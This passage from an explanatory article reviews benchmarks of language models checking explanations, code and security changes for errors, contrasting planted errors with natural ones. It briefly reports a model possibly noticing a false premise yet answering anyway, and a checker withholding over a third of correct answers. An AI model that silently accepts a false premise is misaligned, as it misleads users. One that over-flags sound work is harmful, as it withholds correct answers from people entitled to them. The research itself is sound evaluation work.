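A detection rate describes how a model performed with particular instructions and source material. Testers should therefore publish the exact prompt and say what source material the model had, whether the prompt warned it about errors and how specific the warning was. They should also say whether giving the work a lower mark counted as a detection or the model had to describe the error.

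The tester should then run the same altered answers and clean controls under several conditions. Suppose a checker of technical explanations gets these invented results:

| Condition | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to assess the answer | 40% | 5% | 0.35 |
| Request to check each claim | 65% | 10% | 0.55 |
| Request to check each claim, with an irrelevant passage | 70% | 20% | 0.50 |
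| Request to check each claim, with the relevant passage | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |

The request to check each claim raises *J* from 0.35 to 0.55, which is evidence that the checker had not been using all its knowledge. The irrelevant passage makes it flag more answers but does not help it tell wrong answers from correct ones. The relevant passage raises *J* by a further 0.25, but this could mean that the checker lacked the facts, that the passage helped it recall them, or that comparing two texts is easier than examining one. To find out, the tester would have to start a new conversation without the passage and ask directly about the points where the checker had caught errors only with it.

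## Which specialised errors are still missed

If models lack specialised knowledge, they should catch conceptual errors much less often than slips, which take only careful reading to find. In several tests they do. But conceptual errors can also be harder to catch for reasons that have little to do with the field. They may not affect the final result, or they may conflict only with a distant passage in a long document. A test may also count something as an error that a specialist would accept.

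Most of the error-checking models in these tests are from 2024 or 2025, so the detection rates are largely out of date. Comparisons between kinds of error within one test are less outdated, and a few include models from 2026.

### Wrong facts and wrong sums in 2024

In 2024, the checkers that Doddapaneni and colleagues tested missed over half of the degraded answers on average, but the miss rate varied widely with the kind of question. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the original answers and then damaged them in 22 ways. Students with at least a bachelor's degree vetted every altered answer. In answers to factual questions, GPT-4 Turbo might replace "electricity" with "magnetism", or 1987 with 1887. In answers that required reasoning, it put in wrong sums, units and formulas, and miscopied numbers. The set also included 516 harmless rewrites, which deserved the same score as the originals.

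GPT-4 Turbo then scored the answers in several ways, and the table shows three of them. A changed score counts as a flag in the first two rows, and any score below full marks does in the third. The false-alarm rate was measured on the harmless rewrites, which cover all kinds of question.

| What GPT-4 Turbo had | Factual errors flagged | Reasoning errors flagged | False-alarm rate | *J*, factual | *J*, reasoning |
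|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 46% | 75% | 29% | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| The answer and a scoring guide | 27% | 67% | 4% | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| The answer and the correct original | 89% | 96% | 37% | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The model missed more errors with the scoring guide than with simpler instructions, so Doddapaneni and colleagues concluded that the simpler instructions worked better. But the model also raised far fewer false alarms with the guide, enough to increase *J*. The guide used a three-point scale, which is so coarse that neither an error nor a paraphrase changes the score very often.

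GPT-4 Turbo was much better at detecting reasoning errors than factual ones when it wasn't given the correct original, but the difference almost disappeared when it was. A checker can catch a wrong sum from the numbers next to it, but it may have to remember the right date to catch a wrong one, because nothing else in the answer may contradict it. The model may have lacked the facts, or it may have known them and failed to recall them. The results fit both explanations, since the original both supplies the fact and shows which words have changed.

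Claude 3 Opus did worse with the answer alone, missing 84% of the factual errors and 47% of the reasoning errors. These figures don't compare slips with conceptual errors for either model, because they combine the two. Only 88 of the 494 reasoning errors were wrong formulas, such as 2π*r* in place of π*r*².

### A wrong digit and a wrong rule

*EngTrace* has a more direct comparison. The researchers took 120 correct solutions to engineering problems and altered one step in each. In 60, they changed one digit of an intermediate result. In the other 60, they misstated a rule, criterion or formula but left every number as it was. Four models judged each altered step and, separately, the same step before the change. None of them flagged an unaltered step, so the detection rates in the table are equal to *J*.

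| Judge | Year of model | Wrong digits caught | Wrong rules caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 43 of 60 (72%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 43 of 60 (72%) | 8 of 60 (13%) |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 2026 | 43 of 60 (72%) | 16 of 51 (31%) |
| Grok 4.6 | 2026 | 52 of 60 (87%) | 22 of 60 (37%) |

Every judge caught wrong digits more than twice as often as wrong rules, and the gap was about as wide for the 2026 models as for the 2025 ones. The judges were given the complete correct solution, so they could have caught a wrong rule by comparing the two versions, without remembering the right one. The gap is therefore weaker evidence that models lack engineering knowledge than it appears.

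One of the altered steps suggests another explanation. To calculate the flow in a channel, an engineer needs the hydraulic radius, which is the area *A* of the water's cross-section divided by the length *P* of the channel's edge that touches the water. The original step read *R* = *A*/*P* = 6.48/7.5 = 0.864 m, and the altered one read *R* = *P*/*A* = 6.48/7.5 = 0.864 m. The alteration inverted the formula but left the correct calculation unchanged. GPT-5 and Grok 4.6 classified this as a conceptual error, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro did not.

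A lecturer marking this solution might treat the error as a careless slip by a student who knew the formula. The judges' instructions supported this reading, since they defined a conceptual error as applying the wrong principle or formula, and this student had applied the right one. Some judges seem to have detected a problem without labelling it a conceptual error. If labels of "Other", a category meant for nonsensical or badly formatted steps, also count as catches, the highest score rises to 33 of 60.

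So the wrong rules did not change the results, while a wrong digit disagreed with both the calculation beside it and the correct solution. A fairer comparison would carry the wrong rule through to the result. Nusrat's medical-physics worksheets do this, and the strongest models of October 2026 caught nearly all the errors in them, both slips and errors of method.

*EngTrace* also tested people, though with different errors. Fifteen engineers reviewed the benchmark's computer-generated problems, with four faulty ones hidden among the 30 in each engineer's field. The faults included an exponent of 3/4 instead of 2/3 in the standard formula for channel flow and a reversed sign in the formula for the stress that soil grains carry. Every engineer rejected all four. They had an easier task than the models, because they worked one instance of each problem by hand before seeing the solution, and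 these faults changed the numbers. But most of them also rejected 15 of the 147 problem templates that a panel of three model judges had passed.

### Claims about science

A false claim in a written explanation usually has no accompanying calculation to reveal the error. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) collected highly rated answers from a science forum on Reddit and had a language model make each one false. In 527 answers it negated a statement, and in 474 it replaced a term with another from the same field. Human annotators rejected over 40% of the model's attempts because the altered answer was implausible or not false.

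Nine models judged the answers one at a time. GPT-4o, from 2024, flagged 66% of the altered answers and, according to its published precision, about 32% of the originals. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 90% of the altered answers and about 55% of the originals. Both models have a *J* of about 0.34, despite Llama's much higher detection rate. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from March 2025, had the best *J*, 0.42.

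Wang and colleagues then gave the models only altered answers and asked them to mark the error. Most of the larger models were much better with negations than with replaced terms:

| Model | Negations located | Replaced terms located |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 7% |

The team thinks models miss replaced technical terms more often than negations because noticing them takes deeper understanding. That is plausible, but the scoring also favours negations. A model's mark had to overlap the recorded error by at least half. The recorded error was the whole sentence for a negation but only a word or phrase for a replaced term, so a model that marked the whole sentence would succeed on a negation and fail on a replaced term. The scoring can explain only some of the failures, because 90.6% of the Gemma and Llama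 models' wrong marks in the replaced-term task did not overlap the error at all.

About 61% of those wrong marks were on text unrelated to the error. Since this share was similar for small and large models, Wang and colleagues concluded that scaling alone would not solve the problem. But the share doesn't measure how many errors the models missed. Size greatly improved detection among the Gemma 3 models, where the smallest located 10% of the replaced terms and the largest 46%. None of the nine models had been trained to reason at length before answering, and such training has improved error-finding on other tasks.

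Some of the altered claims are also debatable. In the paper's main example, an answer about ageing says that when cells replicate, there is a small chance of "our DNA" being copied wrongly. The altered version changes this to "our RNA". RNA is the wrong molecule for the argument, but cells do sometimes make mistakes when they produce it, so a generous reader could accept the sentence.

### False premises about quantum computing

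One question in Quantum-Audit contains almost the same false claim as the invented explanation of Shor's algorithm. It asks which optimisation technique works best in practice, "given that" the algorithm gives an exponential speed-up for all NP-complete problems. The right response is to reject the premise. Afane and colleagues wrote 350 questions with false premises and put them to nine models from 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on them but scored only 65.7%, compared with 84% on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions.

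Those two figures exaggerate the difference. Language models had drafted half of the multiple-choice questions from research papers, and Opus 4.5 scored 89.6% on those, against 78.4% on the half that experts wrote. Experts also wrote the false-premise questions, so 78.4% is the better comparison, which reduces the gap from 18 points to about 13. Opus 4.5 scored 79.7% on another 350 expert-written questions, which required an explanation in the model's own words. All nine models scored 8 to 17 points lower on the false-premise questions than on these open questions.

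The remaining gap need not reflect missing knowledge. The models were told to answer these questions, not to check them, and a model may notice a false premise but try to be helpful by answering the nearest sensible question. Afane and colleagues report no matching set of questions with true premises, so it is unknown how often the same models would have objected to those. They also tested people on 30 questions from across the benchmark, and experts averaged about 74%, but they report no separate human score for false premises. A specialist in a hurry might also answer some of those questions as asked.

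### Recent research topics

The multiple-choice results in Quantum-Audit show where the models' knowledge was weak, though the questions did not involve planted errors. The table gives the percentage correct for three leading models of late 2025 and for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from a year earlier.

| Model | Basic concepts | Quantum algorithms | Quantum security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.1 | 82.1 | 73.5 |
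| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.8 | 80.7 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.5 | 75.4 | 69.7 |

Many of the security questions concern recent attacks on quantum hardware, such as QubitHammer, which raises error rates by scheduling operations in a particular way. Afane and colleagues attribute the low scores to the small and unsettled literature on such attacks.

Claude Opus 4.5 was 18 points ahead of Llama on basic concepts but less than 3 points ahead on security. If the security questions had mainly required better reasoning, the stronger model should have kept more of its lead. More likely, both models lacked many of the same facts. But ambiguous or wrongly marked questions would also narrow the gap, because they hold down every model's score.

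Research and agent modes, which let a model consult outside material, improved scores by 5 to 9 points on 500 questions from all topics. These modes also let the model reason for longer, so access to sources may not explain the whole improvement.

When a model misses an error because the topic is rare, it lacks some knowledge, but the gap is narrow. Someone can understand quantum computing well without having read about the QubitHammer attack. If a model accepts the false claim that dynamical decoupling, a standard noise-reduction technique, protects against QubitHammer, the miss is evidence about its knowledge of that attack. It is only weak evidence about whether the model would catch an error in textbook material, such as the false claim about Shor's algorithm.

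### Errors in parallel programs

Specialised code has its own rules, and changing a single word can break one. Auville, de Oliveira Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing MPI mutations for AI error detection*, studied MPI, a standard for programs that run as many separate processes, which exchange data by sending messages. They used an existing set of about 2,000 short artificial programs with labelled errors, and built a second set by using a tool to plant errors in programs from GitHub. The tool might, for example, declare that a message contains floating-point numbers when it contains integers, or add a barrier (a point where each process waits for all the others) that only one process reaches.

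Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, checked for errors in three stages. It first listed the classes of error it suspected. It then confirmed or rejected each suspected class in response to a specialist prompt for that class, and a final prompt had it resolve any remaining doubt. The table shows how often the right class remained after each stage. The first three columns of figures are for the GitHub programs, with just under 200 programs for each class.

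| Class of error | Suspected | Confirmed | Final verdict | Final verdict, short programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls in an order that does not match across processes | 98% | 96% | 95% | 82% |
| Invalid value, such as a negative process number | 95% | 92% | 91% | 79% |
| Processes disagree on a value they should share | 90% | 73% | 65% | 74% |
| Memory used while a message still needs it | 87% | 79% | 63% | 40% |
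| Local mismatch, such as a wrong data type | 78% | 72% | 57% | 99% |
| Missing call | 66% | 63% | 38% | 25% (4 programs) |

The wrong data type is the most informative case. Claude identified local data type mismatches almost every time in the short programs, so it must have known the rule, but it identified only 57% of them in the GitHub programs. Length and missing context are the likely reasons. To see that a data type is wrong, a reader has to find where the program defined the data, which may be hundreds of lines away. Many of the GitHub programs were also single files without the rest of their project.

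Claude did better on the longer GitHub programs than on the short programs for three of the other error classes, so longer code did not always make errors harder to detect. The two collections contain different versions of each error, and some of the short programs were written to test the finer points of the standard. Auville and colleagues say that models struggle most with one-sided communication, in which one process reads or writes another's memory directly. The rules for when this is safe are subtle, so missing or unreliable knowledge is a reasonable explanation for these failures.

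The low figure for missing calls has a different cause, at least in part. The specialist prompt confirmed 63% of these errors, but the final verdict named the right class for only 38%. For the remaining 25% of the errors, the model found the error but then gave a different verdict. It may still have called the program faulty in these cases, because the table counts a verdict as wrong if it names another class of error.

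The pipeline also raised many false alarms, passing only 49% of the GitHub programs that the team had labelled correct. Some of those labels may be wrong, because the team assumed without testing that code from popular projects was correct. When they examined 50 other GitHub programs that small classifiers had confidently flagged, 29 contained an MPI error.

The short programs have more dependable labels, and the instructions had a large effect on the results for these programs. The first two rows of the next table are for single prompts whose only question was whether the program contained an error.

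| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the short programs | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 98% | 55% | 0.43 |
| Refined prompt | 75% | 5% | 0.70 |
| Three-stage pipeline | 88% | 40% | 0.48 |

The refined prompt described the classes of error more precisely and told the model to assume the code was correct unless it had irrefutable evidence otherwise. It missed more errors than the simple prompt but was much better at separating faulty programs from correct ones. It also beat the pipeline by this measure, although the pipeline also had to name the error. Its score of 0.70 may be a little high, because Auville and colleagues refined the prompt using programs from the same collection.

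MUST and ITAC, two established tools that run the program and monitor its behaviour, did better still. Their average recall over faulty and correct programs corresponds to a *J* of about 0.80 for MUST and 0.86 for ITAC. Some of the errors Claude missed may therefore be hard to find by reading alone, however well the reader knows MPI. Many of these errors depend on what several processes do at the same moment, and running the program shows this directly.

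### Errors in computer arithmetic

Computers store most non-whole numbers as floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, and this leads to errors that programmers often overlook. Taldir, Saeed and colleagues tested 17 models released between October 2023 and February 2026 on six kinds of floating-point error in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification* (2026). Some, such as division by zero, are easy to see in the code. Cancellation, the loss of precision from subtracting nearly equal numbers, is less obvious. If a computer keeps seven digits and subtracts 1.234567 from 1.234568, the result is 0.000001, which has only one digit of precision. Underflow occurs when a result is too close to zero for the computer to store it at full precision.

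The test has 90 short C programs, written to produce such errors for some inputs and not for others. One of them takes the logarithm of cos(*x*) − *y*. With *x* = 0 and *y* = −0.5, this is the logarithm of 1.5, and the program runs correctly. With *x* = 0 and *y* = 1.5, it is the logarithm of −0.5, which has no real value, so the program returns NaN ("not a number"). Because the same code is both the faulty item and the clean control, a checker has to work out the values and cannot succeed just by recognising a suspicious line.

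Averaged over the 17 models, the F1 score was 0.83 for division by zero, 0.65 for underflow and about 0.6 for cancellation, but these averages include small models from 2023 and 2024. The best recent models, gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) and Qwen 3.5 27B (February 2026), scored above 0.90 on every kind of error, so the gap between obvious and subtle errors has largely closed on short programs.

The improvement probably comes more from calculation than from new knowledge of numerical analysis. Phi-4 Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model trained to reason step by step, outperformed GPT-4o. Taldir and colleagues also found that models trained this way had their clearest advantage on cancellation and underflow, where a checker has to track a number's size through several operations.

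Some of the earlier failures occurred because the prompts did not define what counted as an error. Qwen3 32B scored 0.67 when given only the names of the six kinds of error. Adding a definition of each raised its score to 0.86, and then asking it to explain each verdict raised the score to 0.89. A numerical analyst might also need the definitions, because the test counts any check of whether two floating-point numbers are equal as an error. Definitions alone raised Gemma 3 27B's score less, from 0.35 to 0.44, partly because it began to report comparison errors everywhere. Then asking for explanations raised its score to 0.63.

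Disagreement about what counts as cancellation may still affect the models' scores on it. The answer key comes mainly from FPChecker, a tool that monitors a program as it runs and reports each suspicious operation. A second tool, Herbgrind, measures whether the final result is inaccurate, and it found most of the reported cancellations harmless. Where the two tools differed, the models' answers tended to match Herbgrind's, and the test marked them wrong. In an earlier round, gpt-oss-120b disagreed with FPChecker on 86 of the 1,130 items, and inspection showed that the model was right on 28 of them. Taldir and colleagues then modified the programs so that FPChecker would catch what it had missed.

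Another test in the same study used a much longer program, a physics simulation that came to about 60,000 tokens (word fragments) including the instructions. The planted error was a calculation that always divides zero by zero and so gives NaN. The simplest version divided a number minus itself by the same expression. In the hardest, the zeros came from variables computed earlier in the program. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Flash identified all three versions correctly. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash got the hardest one half right, identifying the zero in the denominator but not the one in the numerator.

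So these models do not miss an error just because the file is long, and the low scores on whole papers in *FLAWS* are largely due to its filters. But dividing zero by zero is clearly wrong in a physics simulation, and a reader who works out the values will notice it. This trial did not include a harmful cancellation, which looks like any other subtraction.

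## Whether planted errors stand in for natural ones

The researchers who hid a division of zero by zero in that physics simulation knew what they had planted and where, but people who use models to review real work don't know in advance what errors it contains. They need to know what share of natural errors a model will find, and they can estimate this from a detection rate for planted errors only if natural errors are about equally hard to detect.

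### Estimating how many errors remain

In the 1970s, software engineers planted bugs in programs to estimate how many natural ones remained, on the assumption that planted bugs could stand in for natural ones. Harlan Mills of IBM set out the statistics of this technique, called error seeding, in 1972. The US National Bureau of Standards later described the technique in a report on software testing.

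Ecologists use the same reasoning to count the fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a later catch has the mark. In error seeding, a tester plants *S* errors and a team looks for bugs without knowing which ones are planted. Suppose the team finds *s* of the planted errors and also *n* natural ones. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the team has found the same share of each. The estimated total of natural errors, *N*, then follows:

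*n* ÷ *N* = *s* ÷ *S*, so *N* = *nS* ÷ *s*

If a team finds 40 of 50 planted errors and 12 natural errors, the estimated total of natural errors is 12 × 50 ÷ 40 = 15, which leaves 3 still to be found.

But suppose the team finds only 40% of natural errors, compared with 80% of planted ones. The 12 natural errors it found are then 40% of 30, so 18 remain rather than the estimated 3. The team's counts are the same in both cases, so it has no way of noticing that its estimate is too low by a factor of six.

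Mills also worked out how confident a team can be in such an estimate. If it finds all *S* planted errors, and no more than *E* natural ones, its confidence that the program contained at most *E* natural errors is

*S* ÷ (*S* + *E* + 1)

A team that finds all 99 of its planted errors and no natural ones can be 99% confident that the program has no errors, but only if the two kinds of error are alike. If the planted errors are all slips and the natural ones are conceptual, a team that is good at spotting slips could reach 99% confidence in a program that is badly wrong.

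### Mutants and real bugs

Mutation testing relies on the similar assumption that tests able to expose small changes will also expose subtler bugs. The National Bureau of Standards report calls this the "coupling effect" and notes that nobody can prove it, so evidence for it has to come from a wide variety of programs. In the earlier comparison on Java programs, mutants written by language models resembled real bugs more closely than rule-based ones did.

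The coupling effect is about tests that run the program, but a checker usually only reads it. A test that searches a sorted list for each of its values will expose a faulty binary search whether a tool changed `<=` to `<` or a programmer misunderstood the algorithm and wrote the whole loop wrong. A reader might spot the changed symbol but accept the misconceived loop, because its lines are consistent with each other. Even a strong coupling effect would therefore not show that a model's detection rate for mutants also applies to natural bugs, so a tester has to try the same checker on both.

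### One system, planted and natural errors

Venkat and Anjali made this comparison in October 2026 with a system that answers questions about databases. GPT-5.1 translates the question into SQL, the standard database language, runs the query and writes up the result. The system gives the answer a confidence score, which determines whether it shows the answer, shows it with a warning or withholds it. The score combines automatic checks, such as whether every table in the query exists, with a judge model's verdicts and the agreement among five attempts at the question. Venkat and Anjali founded the company that develops the system, but their results are unfavourable to it.

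They planted eight kinds of error in answers labelled correct, with 60 errors of each kind. When an error changed the query, they ran the new query and had the model rewrite its answer to match the wrong result. An automatic check could catch four of the kinds, such as a reference to a table that does not exist, and the system withheld every answer with one of these. Catching the other four depended on the judge model. The table shows how often the system withheld the same answers with and without each of those errors.

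| Planted error | Withheld with the error | Withheld without it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date filter shifted by a year | 90% | 42% | 48 |
| Wrong operation, such as an average instead of a sum | 75% | 38% | 37 |
| Reversed intent, such as lowest instead of highest | 75% | 33% | 42 |
| Part of the answer missing | 70% | 33% | 37 |

GPT-5.1 also made natural errors in 410 of 1,515 answers. The system withheld 43.7% of these wrong answers and 35.7% of the correct ones, a difference of only 8 percentage points.

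The system's detection rate for natural errors is a little more than half its rate for planted ones, but the gap is much wider once false alarms on the clean controls are counted. The system withholds over a third of all correct answers, largely because its judge flags unsupported remarks that GPT-5.1 adds around them. *J* is between 0.37 and 0.48 for the planted errors in the table, but only 0.08 for the natural ones. In two later runs with a rebuilt set-up, one on a different benchmark, *J* for natural errors was about 0.06.

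Error seeding would have badly underestimated the number of errors the system missed. Someone who checked every withheld answer would have found about 179 natural errors. With a 75% detection rate for planted errors, the formula gives 179 ÷ 0.75, or about 239 errors in all, which leaves about 60 in the answers that the system did not withhold. Those answers actually contained 231 errors.

Some of those 410 answers may not have been wrong, because the labels came from another model. When Venkat and Anjali relabelled the answers with a rebuilt version of the labeller, 114 labels changed from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. But mislabelling would explain little of the gap. If all 114 were right, and the system withheld them as often as other correct answers, its detection rate for the rest would be about 47%.

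A better explanation is that the planted errors matched the checks. The system's designers had listed the failures they expected and written a check for each, and the experiment then planted those same failures. GPT-5.1's own errors were often different. It rarely invented a table, for instance. A more typical failure was a valid query that answered a different question from the one the user asked.

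Venkat and Anjali illustrate this with a question about how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. A reasonable query counts the rows whose location column names that state, and returns 2. The true answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state in the first characters of each site's identifier. The query would pass a check that the table and column exist and that the matching rows were counted correctly. To catch the error, a checker would have to know how this organisation keeps its records.

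### An apparent collapse on real code

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026), a study of code review, found an even larger gap, but its planted and natural errors differed in so many other ways that the gap is hard to interpret. The study tested five models on 100 short code changes with planted bugs and 50 real pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from projects such as React and Flask. A tool planted the bugs using 13 rules, for example by removing a check for missing values. The table shows each model's F1 score on both sets and the average number of problems it reported per real pull request.

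| Model | F1, planted bugs | F1, real pull requests | Problems reported per real pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.847 | 0.066 | 2.0 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.804 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.796 | 0.050 | 1.1 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 0.774 | 0.008 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.753 | 0.038 | 0.9 |

Kumar and colleagues concluded that tests with planted bugs can overstate a model's ability by a factor of up to twelve. They found that scores fell steeply as changes got longer. The median change was 5 lines in the planted set and 117 lines in the real one. No planted change was longer than 40 lines, while 48 of the 50 real ones had at least 50, so the study can compare almost no planted and real changes of similar length.

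The answer key for the real bugs was also much less reliable. The tool recorded exactly where it had planted each bug, but for the real ones, the researchers treated every piece of code removed or changed by the fix as the location of a bug. Programmers often tidy the surrounding code when they fix something, so a model that found only the actual bug would appear to have missed several. The real pull requests were the ones that fixed the bugs, and Kumar and colleagues do not make clear whether the models reviewed the fix itself, where the bug was already gone, or a reversed version of it.

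Another result from the same study suggests that these problems matter. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an F1 of 0.364 on 50 other real pull requests, for which people had listed 136 comments that a good review should make. This is more than five times its F1 on the study's own real set, though still far below its F1 on planted bugs. Some of the 116 comments that counted against it may have been valid but missing from the list.

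The models also rank differently on the two sets. Minimax M2.7 came second on planted bugs and last on real pull requests, while GPT-5.4 mini came last on planted bugs and third on real pull requests. The scores on real pull requests are all so close to zero that their ranking means little, but the difference is still a reason not to choose a reviewer by its score on short planted bugs.

### Natural errors made by models

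Other researchers have avoided planted errors. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) argued in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* that artificial mistakes cannot show how well models detect errors in realistic settings. Their benchmark, ReaLMistake, has 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, in which experts marked the errors. Those two models had to write mathematics problems that met a list of requirements, check claims against evidence, and decide whether questions could be answered. The table shows detection rates for two of the strongest checkers of the time, and for human experts on a sample.

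| Checker | Whose answers | Mathematics problems | Claims and evidence | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 60% | 12% | 13% |
| GPT-4 | Llama 2 | 87% | 55% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | 36% | 39% | 26% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 | 73% | 33% | 13% |
| Human experts | GPT-4 | 82% | 96% | 86% |

GPT-4 caught far more of Llama 2's errors than of GPT-4's on all three tasks. Claude 3 Opus caught fewer of Llama 2's errors than of GPT-4's on two of the tasks, so Llama 2's errors were not simply easier to find. GPT-4 seems to have had particular trouble with errors from its own family of models. The fluency reading predicts this, since a model is likely to find its own wording plausible. But a gap in GPT-4's knowledge would also have this effect, because it would both cause the error and keep GPT-4 from detecting it.

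GPT-4 also rarely flagged an answer as wrong. Its published precision implies that it flagged only about 1% of the correct GPT-4 answers about claims and evidence, so a cautious threshold may explain many of its misses. In the same set of answers, Llama 2 70B caught 83% of the errors but also flagged about 85% of the correct answers, which gives a *J* of roughly 0. These models are now far out of date, but the comparison is worth repeating with current ones.

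The database study has some newer evidence that a different model can help find errors. Venkat and Anjali had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the questions in their second benchmark, and its result differed from GPT-5.1's in 28% of cases. GPT-5.1 was still right in 81% of those cases, but this was below its overall rate of 92.6%, so disagreement between the two models was a sign of error.

### Real bugs in code review

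Recent tests on real code changes have found much higher detection rates than ReaLMistake did. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built CRBugBench, a benchmark drawn from the history of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers pointed out half of its 1,000 bugs before the change was merged into the program. The other half escaped review, and people reported and fixed them later. The researchers traced each of these fixes back to the change that introduced the bug. They checked 40 bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real and detectable from the available material.

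The checker is an agent that can search the project and run code. It receives the change as it stood before anyone fixed the bug, and it isn't told that there is one. It gets credit if one of its first five comments describes the known bug. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those caught only afterwards. Its average over both halves was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about five months older. Detection of natural bugs is therefore improving quickly, as the passing-weakness reading predicts.

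Across six leading models, 95.6% of reviews opened the file containing the bug and 80.2% commented on that file, but only 56.2% identified the bug. Failing to look in the right place was therefore not the main reason the models missed bugs. Even strong models sometimes relied on what the programmer had written about the code. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because a comment and the description of the change both stated what the code was supposed to do.

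Because the code is public, some models may have seen the later fixes in training. Yang and colleagues therefore made 800 more tasks from a large company's private code. Detection rates on these tasks were up to 25.5 points lower. Memory of public code may explain part of the drop, but the private bugs were also harder. Only 23% of them were visible in the change itself, compared with 46% of the public ones, and this difference accounts for about a fifth of the drop.

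Results for security flaws span a similar range. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 real changes that had introduced a vulnerability into one of nine widely used projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. They confirmed most of the flaws by checking that the same attack failed on the program before the change, succeeded after it, and failed again once the flaw was repaired.

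In the SecPRBench benchmark, a review counts as a detection only if it explains the cause of the flaw. Detection rates ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6. GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 were within about four points of Grok, and all eight models missed 23 of the flaws.

The average detection rate was 63% under the strict scoring rule, but would have been about 88% if any complaint about a file containing the flaw had counted. In 68% of the misses, the model complained about such a file but described a different problem. The looser rule would also have counted about three-quarters of the reviews of the repaired code as detections, even though the flaw was no longer there.

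Yang and colleagues also say they used the original changes to avoid a problem with many earlier security tests, which undo a later fix and present the result as a new change. The flaw in such a test is natural, but the change is artificial and shows the reviewer which code was later repaired. A real change may leave the faulty code untouched. In Wasmtime, a program that runs other programs in isolation, one change altered which kind of table number a function expected. Existing code elsewhere still passed the old kind, so a reviewer could find the flaw only by looking beyond the changed lines.

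### Why planted errors may be easier to find

A planted error usually affects one place in an otherwise correct answer, so something nearby often contradicts it. A natural error may come from a misunderstanding that affects the whole answer. If a student believes that Shor's algorithm solves all NP-complete problems quickly, the introduction, example and conclusion will all reflect this, so comparing them won't reveal the error. Testers can imitate this by carrying an error through the rest of the text, as Castro and colleagues did with the missing correction for porous material.

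Natural errors can also involve several parts of a program at once. In SecPRBench, Yang and colleagues found that models detected about seven in ten flaws when the cause lay in one file, but fewer than four in ten when it spanned five or more. Logic errors, which are errors of judgement about what a program should do, were also harder to detect. Models found about half of them, compared with nearly three-quarters of the flaws in memory handling. Mutation operators produce few errors of either harder kind.

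### Why they may be harder

Many testers keep only the planted errors that a strong model has already missed. Natural errors are often selected in the opposite way, because they enter a benchmark only after somebody has noticed them. McAleese and colleagues say this is why people found the planted bugs in the CriticGPT study harder to spot than the natural ones. CRBugBench shows the same effect among natural bugs: Claude Opus 5 did 15 points better on bugs that reviewers had caught before the merge than on bugs they had missed. Bugs that nobody has found are missing from every such benchmark, and they may be harder still.

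A naturally wrong answer also tends to contain more than one mistake. In ReaLMistake, at least 39% of the mathematics problems Llama 2 wrote had both a reasoning error and a broken requirement, which is nearly half of its wrong answers on that task. A checker can correctly reject such an answer by noticing either mistake. In most planted-error tests, the checker has only one error to find, and the rest of the answer was written by someone who knew the subject.

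### Which test to use

Planted errors are better than natural ones for finding out why a checker fails, because the tester can change one thing at a time and build matched sets of items, as Nusrat did. Natural errors rarely come in such sets. The tester can also give the checker the same item without the error to measure its false-alarm rate. Neither CRBugBench nor SecPRBench measures this rate. In CRBugBench, Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and the researchers did not establish how many of the comments unrelated to the known bug were right.

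A tester can also plant errors that no model has seen in training. Planting errors is especially useful in a narrow field such as quantum cryptography, where collecting enough documented natural errors could take years.

Natural errors are much better than planted ones for estimating how many errors a checker will miss in actual use. Testers cannot correct a planted-error score with a fixed ratio, because the ratio between the two detection rates varies. It was well below 1 in the database study, and it may be above 1 in tests that keep only errors a strong model has missed. It may also change with each new model.

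Experts can estimate the remaining errors most directly by examining a random sample of the answers that the checker passed. If they look at 200 such answers and find 6 wrong, about 3% of the passed answers are wrong, with a 95% interval of 1.4% to 6.4%. This method works even if planted errors differ from natural ones, but experts have to read 200 answers carefully and may miss some errors themselves, as the *BMJ*'s reviewers did.
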